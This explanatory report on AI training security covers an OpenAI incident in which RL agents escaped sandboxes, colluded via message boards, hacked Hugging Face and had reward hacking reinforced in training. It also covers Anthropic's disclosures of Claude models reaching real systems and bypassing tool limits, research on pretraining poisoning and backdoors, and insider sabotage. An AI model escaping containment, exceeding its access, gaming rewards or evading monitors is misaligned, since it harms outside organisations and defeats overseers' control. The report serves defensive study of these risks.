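Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier RL runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the intrusion happened. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools.

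The monitoring works in stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The monitoring depends partly on models writing down their reasoning, and it is uncertain how reliable this will be, since the UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

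OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. If a run spends 10,000 chip-hours on generating attempts, monitoring them would take about 2,000 more. Because the run also uses compute to update the weights, monitoring adds less than 20% to its total compute, though that still takes a lot of expensive hardware.

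OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the test kept running because nobody had decided that it needed to stop. The new rule reverses that default, which may be the most useful change on the list and is certainly among the easiest to make.

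It could still be too slow, since the two periods add up to an hour. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload took only 50 minutes to go from their first known write to an outside platform to using a tool they had set up there. OpenAI says it is working on ways to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, and eventually on fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, because the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour after studying the incident. The claim also concerns detection, and people had already detected a good deal in May and June, but the information did not reach someone who understood it and had the authority to stop the run.

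### Setting models against the walls

OpenAI tested the new environment by directing teams of its strongest models, including an unreleased model called GPT-6 Astra Cyber, to attack it. The agents tried to get online, cross internal security boundaries and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated, and they had some success at all three. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. 凤凰网 quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found flaws in almost all of the services it had kept connected, which gave them restricted internet access.

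OpenAI patched the flaws it found, tightened its network limits, informed suppliers and sent fixes to open-source projects whose software it uses. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way to escape that its monitors would miss. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

This kind of testing can give much more convincing evidence that a boundary is weak than that it is strong. It covers only what today's models can find, and the next model trained behind the boundary will probably be better at finding weaknesses. Outside testers help but don't remove the problem. In October, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

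### When an escape changes the weights

A sandbox is supposed to protect the outside world from the model and the training from the outside world. In this case, both protections failed.

Some of the agents that set up the second message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were open. RL makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. Suppose an agent can't finish a task, finds the answer in another agent's note and receives full marks. The weight update then favours looking for notes as well as the skill the task was meant to teach, and closing the channel afterwards does not undo it.

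OpenAI's later review found signs of this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Probing of the surrounding infrastructure also increased. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward for the copy.

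The open channel probably does not explain all of it. OpenAI thinks the agents began communicating during legitimate training, where they learned to cooperate through an official tool, and then carried the behaviour over to places without that tool. It says this likely contributed to the July events, a level of confidence that seems about right for evidence from a review after the fact.

This was a failure of integrity even if nobody edited the data, the code or the stored weights. No one with authority had approved the process that produced the weights, because the real training environment included a message board and the approved one did not. Checksums would still match, and access logs for the training code would look normal. To find the affected models, a developer needs records of when the channel was open, which runs could reach it, and which later models descend from those runs. On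 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. But it also says that agents in training runs for "some OpenAI models" learned to improvise channels in rare cases, and it is much harder to say what traces that leaves.

Agents also threatened integrity more directly by replacing a trusted piece of test software in the shared service with a version they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access. After an agent escapes, anything it could have written to is suspect, including the inputs to other runs.

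### Criticism of OpenAI's account

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, and two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor did so. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found METR's report far more alarming than OpenAI's, which had disappointed him. He approved of several of the practical steps but saw little self-reflection about decision-making, safety culture or the company's approach to alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on signals that the company had missed or not acted on.

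OpenAI concedes part of this. The shorter account says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says "could have" instead. Both say that the company is still reviewing how it handles such signals, and OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The review and the promised rules answer the complaint about procedure better than the complaint about culture. Neither account does much to explain why experienced staff thought on 27 June that the test could continue.

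OpenAI's own figures make it hard to accept its partial defence that the incident came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, so more than a fifth of the test may have been impossible, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each of these conditions was ordinary, and it took no unusual bad luck for them to occur together. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents, which also suggests that the problem was broader than one week in July.

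### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had similar trouble, mostly through misconfiguration. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. According to the test instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but it was actually online. In a similar OpenAI case at Irregular, an outside evaluator, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model attacked the real site. OpenAI says no sophisticated escape was involved.

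These cases were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that had internet access, including an incident from January 2026 that it did not identify until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A developer that does not know which of its sandboxes had internet access has to run a search like this to find out what its models did.

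On 9 October, Anthropic published more cases, this time from internal use as well as tests, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less serious than in the earlier incidents.

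On the same day, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion within weeks of each other, although OpenAI's rule mainly covers training and Anthropic's mainly covers testing.

### How much the sandbox can carry

Security specialists tend to see this as a familiar engineering problem. Several told Axios at the Black Hat conference in August that agents leaving their test environments were nothing new, and that the surprise was how little the AI companies could see in real time (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026). The Stack noted that, on OpenAI's early account, the sandbox design was not the problem, since the agents left through a service that OpenAI had deliberately connected. The later technical report complicates that account a little, because on 9 July two agents separately gained full control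 of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. After that first layer failed, OpenAI's network controls blocked one of the agents until it went through the shared service, which the controls allowed as an exception for packages.

That supports fixing the architecture before drawing broad conclusions about AI. But even a good sandbox might not be enough. Some connections have to remain, almost all of them turned out to have flaws, and configuration mistakes occurred at OpenAI, Irregular and Anthropic's testing partner. A developer that intends to sell a model also can't keep it isolated forever.

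The case for relying more on the model's own behaviour is clearest when the model has been given the access that containment would otherwise block. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Better isolation would have prevented the harm only by removing the access that the evaluators had chosen to grant. The institute has since stopped granting that access by default.

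Some of OpenAI's agents did show restraint in July. A few read the message board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and left. Another hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted permission it had no right to give. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task looks broken or impossible. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it also found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, though quite a few attacks may still remain across millions of attempts.

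During training, however, the developer is still teaching the model to behave well. An RL run may be reinforcing the wrong habits, as OpenAI's did, just when the developer would like to depend on good behaviour. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on containment early in a model's life, and more on alignment as the model gains access to real systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they need security as well as alignment. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributes its incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, it proposed that developers should have to produce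 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Under the proposal, somebody would at least have to justify a decision to restart a run, such as the one OpenAI's staff made with the tests on 7 July.

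## Poisoned training data

The controls described so far apply to people, programs and models that work for the developer or run on its machines. Most of the people who write a model's pretraining data don't work for the developer. Access control protects a web page only after the developer has downloaded it, when the page may already be poisoned.

Collecting training data from respectable websites gives limited protection, because strangers can post on those sites too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies several of the largest open pretraining datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages.

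### Bad data, hostile inputs and theft

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) points out that large models tolerate the many random errors in web text, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error can plant a specific fault. A few hundred pages that all connect the same phrase with the same behaviour can do this because they pull the model in the same direction, while the errors in a million misspelt pages pull it in many different ones.

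A jailbreak or other hostile input does not change a finished model's weights, so its effect usually ends with the conversation. Poisoned training data does change the weights, and every copy of the model inherits the change. A backdoor requires both poisoned data and a later input that triggers it.

Stealing training data breaches confidentiality without altering the data, but an attacker can combine theft with poisoning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines poisoning as a way to extract proprietary data.

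### The early studies counted percentages

Before 2023, research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset and studied the effects. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could do this in practice, examining ten popular datasets. Some were lists of links, so the content could change between the curator's inspection and the developer's download. Others were snapshots of publicly editable sites, taken at predictable times, so a snapshot could preserve a malicious edit that moderators removed minutes later. The team estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time, and the cases involving Pliny the Liberator came later.

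Zhang, Rando and colleagues then tested how this kind of poison could affect a chatbot in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and gave the models ordinary post-training on clean data. Three of the four planted behaviours survived post-training: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a private prompt after a trigger, and favouring a particular product or false claim. Obeying harmful requests after a trigger did not survive. The gibberish behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

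Percentages like these were somewhat reassuring because larger models need more data. To poison 0.1% of a trillion training tokens, an attacker would have to write a billion tokens and get them collected.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents or on their number. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for a total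 of 72 models.

The attack aimed only to make the model produce gibberish after a particular trigger and write normally otherwise. Researchers can measure this during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an assistant. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of each run, even though the larger models had by then been trained on far more clean text.

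The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each standard dataset gives their share.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 in 333,000 |
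| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 619,000 |

At the 0.1% poisoning rate that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, the largest dataset would have contained about 155,000 poisoned documents of this length. Even at their 0.001% rate, it would have contained about 1,500.

Because the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, not a percentage of the dataset, doubling the dataset doesn't increase the attacker's work, and it gives poison more places to enter. Filtering also becomes much harder. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come as 260 million documents, and a filter catches all 250 poisoned ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would discard 2.6 million good documents, and anyone checking the flagged documents would read about 10,000 good ones for each poisoned one. If 10,000 poisoned documents had got in, a filter that caught 97.5% of them would still leave 250. A defence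 doesn't have to catch every poisoned document, though, since 100 were too few for the attack to work.

Smaller experiments supported the result. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In the curve they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, although they warn that other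 formulas could fit the same points.

### Getting through data preparation

Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the datasets. An outsider's text must first get through the developer's data preparation, which removes most web text. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment on a web page gets through by multiplying the probabilities that the page has a comment section, that the text-extraction software keeps the comment, and that the page then passes the filters for format, language and quality.

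0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of pages would therefore carry a planted comment into the final dataset. That is roughly twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters the team used. At this rate, someone would have to try planting comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. The team worked on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live websites.

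The comparison with 250 documents probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of Souly and colleagues' documents, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments would be enough. Websites may also block bots in ways that a stored copy doesn't reveal, and commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters.

The filters removed most pages, but for ordinary faults such as repetition or poor quality rather than for planted text. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with natural comments 7.2%, a difference the team did not consider significant. Poisoned advertisements failed completely because their text never appears in the extracted pages. Some developers have another model rewrite web text to improve it. Rewriting removed gibberish and similar oddities but preserved about two-thirds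 of planted opinions.

Poisoned text can get into the dataset and still have little influence on the model. Graf and colleagues also pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data in which up to 0.1% of tokens came from text favouring one company over a rival. At 0.1%, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning on clean data, which teaches a model to answer requests, reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to under 3. The larger models generally kept less of the effect than the smaller ones.

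### When the proportion still matters

The fixed count may apply more to backdoors than to poisoning in general. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to favor a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, using examples that did not openly mention it. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, a proportion of 40% in both cases.

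A plausible explanation is that clean examples compete with poisoned ones. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does little to remove the model's response to that trigger. A general attitude comes up constantly in clean text, so training keeps shifting it back towards normal.

Overall quality also depends on the proportion. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoned share ε of its training data rises. They compared the perplexity P of poisoned and clean models that were otherwise matched, and found approximately

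P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

where C is a constant and a determines how quickly the damage grows. The simplest theory predicts that a is 2. A well-trained model is at the bottom of a valley whose height represents prediction error. A little poison moves it sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the height increases with the square of that distance. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter.

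The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues prove that no theory of this smooth kind can generically produce such exponents. They propose that rare, highly informative examples are the cause. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples resists poison but learns less from the rare good ones, and the best compromise depends on the amount of poison. In their simplified, exactly solvable model, q describes how quickly extreme examples become scarce. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the data grows in step with the number of quantities to be learned, and 2 − 2/q when there is far more data than that.

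For q = 3, these exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33. Removing nine-tenths of the poison would reduce the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 22-fold in the second, compared with 100-fold under the simple square law. Filtering may therefore help much less than intuition suggests. However, the theory concerns general quality and does not predict whether a backdoor will work, and its link to real language-model training is only a hypothesis.

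### What remains unproven

The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights, and frontier models are far larger. The number of poisoned documents needed held steady while the dataset grew about twentyfold, which is good evidence that it would hold for somewhat larger models but weaker evidence for a run on many trillions of tokens. If it did hold at 10 trillion tokens, the same 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about one in 24 million.

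Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a complex one needs more poison. In the closest test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept all of the post-training, including reinforcement learning, clean. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared.

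With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger of ordinary text that could occur naturally on the target's machines, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The middle-sized agent did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. A rare string hidden in unrelated material was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5% for the largest agent. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

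This shows that a harmful action can survive full post-training, at least in small models, but the attack needed a lot of poison. The 0.1% corresponds to about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rarer trigger, and the attack succeeded on 1.4% of requests in a single run, a rate that could still matter for an agent with millions of users. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 that reliably planted gibberish. So the evidence does not show that 250 documents can make a deployed agent run malicious commands.

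The studies conflict on how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after post-training, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference. The two studies used different behaviours, poison and training recipes, so it is hard to say which trend a frontier model would follow. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as severe at commercial scale, but nobody has published a test of this. Commercial runs often add a phase of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is unknown.

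### What the published defences catch

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the release notice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, says the guidance is intended for defence contractors, federal agencies, and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure. Frontier developers are not the main audience, but the guidance covers most of the defences researchers have proposed. It acknowledges that web-scale filtering is "a best-effort endeavor".

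The first defence is to choose sources carefully. NSA advises using authoritative sources where possible, and advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways of establishing trust. This excludes obviously malicious or unreliable sites, but misses poisoned text on good sites, including in their comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or giving less weight to pages that accept them from anyone. That would block the route they studied, but would also lose some useful discussion. NSA also suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. This works against an attacker who controls one site, but less well against one who can comment on thousands, because the same person may have written the text on many pages.

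Freezing and hashing a dataset protects it from changes made after the curator has selected the data. The curator publishes a hash, or checksum, for every item, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues recommended this for datasets made of links, and six of the ten they examined adopted it. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized image, so the developer loses some good data. It can't detect poison that was already there when the curator computed the hashes, and a fresh web crawl has no trusted original to compare with. For snapshots of sites that the public edits, curators can randomise the order in which they copy pages, or hold back recent edits until moderators have reviewed them, though subtle edits may still pass review.

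Filtering has the most varied record. The guidance recommends anomaly-detection algorithms, which flag statistically unusual examples. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that this often fails because stealthy poison looks statistically normal. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 good ones from a mathematics dataset. Most of the filters they tried found none. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much of the poison a filter finds with how often its alarms are right.

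Draganov and colleagues gave their language-model filters an unrealistic advantage by telling them exactly how the poisoning worked and what it targeted. The same kind of filter had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, but it caught less than 6% of theirs. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more, though not reliably. On one version of GPT-4.1, it reduced how often the model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite from 78% to 24%, but on another, the figure for the United Kingdom only fell from 50% to 44%. The whole dataset was poisoned in these tests, so the results apply more to buying fine-tuning data from an untrustworthy supplier than to a few bad pages in a web crawl.

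A more promising approach looks for patterns across the whole dataset, since poisoned examples have to push the model in a common direction to have much effect. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for datasets of images and captions. It suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 configurations and kept more clean data than some competing methods. However, it removes good examples from datasets that contain no poison, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to adapt.

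Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so it catches poison that an attacker posts in the same form everywhere. It misses poison that is reworded or copied into different surrounding text. Graf and colleagues' document-level deduplication did not change how many planted comments survived, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

Provenance records track where data came from and who changed it, without judging its content. The guidance recommends a signed ledger that allows additions but no changes to earlier entries, with each revision signed by whoever makes it. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a run, the developer should abort training and audit the data. This can expose changes that staff or compromised software made after the data was recorded, but it won't catch a page that was already poisoned. Against poison from outside, the records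 mainly help after somebody finds a bad source, when the developer can look up what else came from it and which runs used it. Repairing a pretrained model may still require training it again from the start.

Clean data is the last defence, and its timing matters. The guidance suggests that when there are few poisoned examples, developers can add enough good ones to "outnumber" them. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, undercut that advice for backdoors, because mixing in about twenty times as much clean text did not help. Training on clean data after the poisoned data worked better. Continued pretraining slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, and training the models to answer German questions in English nearly eliminated it in Pythia. That second test favoured the defender, however, because the corrective examples directly addressed the planted behaviour, and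 a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples so well.

Hu and colleagues' post-training was more like that situation. On their largest model, the stronger backdoor succeeded on 92.0% of requests after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferred answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. They conclude that developers can't count on post-training to clean up poisoned data. Besides controlling sources and searching the finished model for backdoors, a developer can limit what an agent may do and check risky commands before they run. These last two measures work even if nobody knows the trigger.

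## Tampering through software, hardware and staff

Software, chips and staff can each alter a training run without changing any document in the approved dataset. Staff can also change much of the software and hardware that the run uses.

### Borrowed code and models

Most training runs depend on open-source libraries such as PyTorch, which in turn depend on other libraries. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's approach and distinguishes vulnerabilities from attacks. A vulnerability is usually an unintentional flaw that a developer inherits with a component. Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging tool, affected millions of applications and devices, partly because the tool could be up to twelve layers deep in their dependencies. An attack is a deliberate change made before delivery. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted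 malicious code in the update process for a piece of network software. Customers installed the update from their usual supplier, which gave the intruders a way into thousands of companies and the US government.

Build systems, which turn source code into finished programs, also need protection. Someone who controls the build can alter the finished program without changing the source code, so a reviewer who reads the source won't find the tampering.

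Downloaded models add another risk, because some model file formats can run code when a program opens them. In 2023 and early 2024, several models shared on Hugging Face contained malicious code that could steal data or let an attacker run programs on the user's computer. Safer formats prevent this by storing only the model's weights, but those weights can still contain a backdoor.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) also cites malware that reached PyTorch users through a counterfeit dependency. Misplaced trust in components played a part at OpenAI in 2026 too. A fault on the supplier's side helped Hacktron get in, and OpenAI's own agents replaced test software, which was a supply-chain compromise with no known victim.

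### The ByteDance intern

In the best-documented insider case, posts on Chinese social media in October 2024 accused an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, of planting malicious code in its training systems. Fortune (2024) reported claims of up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training jobs. But it called the rumoured scale, more than 8,000 chips and losses above $10 million, seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

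ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and that official projects and other business were unaffected. The trial court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the judgment, reported that Tian also forfeited his wages. Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as his three years' wages plus legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are part of that sum or on top of it. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

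By then Tian had given his own account on a podcast. Within a day, former colleagues published a long statement contradicting it. 钛媒体's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* compared both with ByteDance's notices.

| | Tian, 2026 | ByteDance, 2024 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | About five times in some ten days | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
| Motive | Anger at an intern who was stopping other people's jobs | Dissatisfaction with the allocation of resources | His own project's shortage of chips |
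| Target | That intern's jobs only | A research team's training jobs | Two projects, one of them a large video model called Goku |
| Means | A program that stopped or froze jobs | Writing and altering code | Changes to shared training software and to a downloaded model |

Tian admits that he interfered, and calls it a "vigilante act". The dispute is over how much he did and why. The colleagues' statement includes what it presents as internal records and code, and 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) reports five named witnesses. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked three of them and found that two were joint first authors on Goku. This is good evidence that the statement comes from people who were there, but it does not establish that Tian caused every fault they list. After months of unexplained failures, they might well attribute some ordinary faults to him.

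According to the colleagues, Goku's training at first broke down every day or two, and later it could not run for even two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched it around the clock. Tian attended the meetings where they discussed possible causes, then adjusted his code to avoid their checks. On 30 July, someone happened to notice strange code in the training software on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the matter went no further until the next day, when a colleague found suspicious programs in his personal directory.

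The contents of the installed software and the login history therefore identified a suspect after months of debugging had failed to. An earlier chance to investigate was missed in March, when a small project was getting poor results with a copy of a public language model. The trouble disappeared when one of the project's developers downloaded the model again, and nobody found out why. The colleagues now allege that Tian had altered the first copy. Comparing the checksums of the two files would have shown immediately that they differed.

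In a second insider case, an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang received a prison sentence of five years and ten months. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. According to DoNews' *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, an automatically generated brief, he logged in to a decommissioned cluster without permission and deleted 89 terabytes of training data. The brief calls the deletion accidental, which is hard to reconcile with the prison sentence. Whether or not it was intended, a company notices a deletion that large and knows what data it has to restore.

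### Faults with nobody behind them

The ByteDance team had good reason not to suspect sabotage, because large training runs fail constantly. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, as cited by 虎嗅网, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 graphics chips. That is nearly eight a day, or one every three hours. For each chip it is very rare:

54 days × 16,384 chips ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 2,100 chip-days per interruption

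At that rate, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days. Goku seems to have started with roughly that many, since the colleagues say it had about as many chips as Tian's project, which used more than a thousand. Its early breakdowns, every day or two, were therefore close to what ordinary faults would produce. The later breakdowns, every two or three hours, were about twenty times as frequent as expected for 1,000 chips. Even if Goku had grown to 4,000 chips, it would have stopped only about once every 13 hours at Meta's rate. The comparison is rough, because Meta's cluster was probably more mature, but it suggests that a team could have recognised the later failures as abnormal without knowing their cause.

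Meta's figure counts only jobs that stopped, so it sets no upper bound on how often silent data corruption occurs. In silent data corruption, a defective chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and the run continues. Because the chips in a large run combine their results at each step, one chip's mistake can enter the weights that all of them use next.

Several clues help distinguish accident from sabotage. A hardware fault usually stays with one machine, so moving the job to another should end the trouble. Altered software causes trouble wherever it is installed, and it differs from a trusted copy. Failures that affect only one team's jobs are unlikely to be random, though a badly written program might cause them. None of these clues is decisive. Many faults are intermittent, and as 凤凰网 notes of the ByteDance team, a run that recovers after a change may have recovered for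 some other reason. Tampering with firmware, the software built into a device, would be even harder to recognise, because it could affect a single machine, as a bad chip does, while all the ordinary files on that machine matched their checksums.

If Meta had investigated every fault as a possible crime, it would have had eight cases a day. It makes more sense to compare installed software with trusted copies automatically and continuously, and to have people investigate only faults that are concentrated around one project or occur much more often than expected from the cluster's history. Repeating parts of the computation on other machines can catch wrong results whatever their cause.

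### Secret loyalties and the neglect of integrity

Sabotage of the kind alleged at ByteDance makes a model worse or delays it. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, worry more about what they call subversion, in which the model still works well but serves somebody else. They argue that defences against subversion are far behind those against theft, and that there is no equivalent of RAND's scale for tampering. They concede that a corrupted model would embarrass a company much as a stolen one would. But the prospect of embarrassment is an incentive only if somebody finds out, and a successful subversion may never be discovered.

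The worst form of subversion they describe is the secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model would look for ways to help its patron in any situation, instead of waiting for a trigger as a backdoored model does, and would adapt to avoid discovery. The attacker might use the same training techniques for both, and the difference would come from how capable the model is. A secretly loyal model could also pass on its loyalty by corrupting the training data it generates for its successors.

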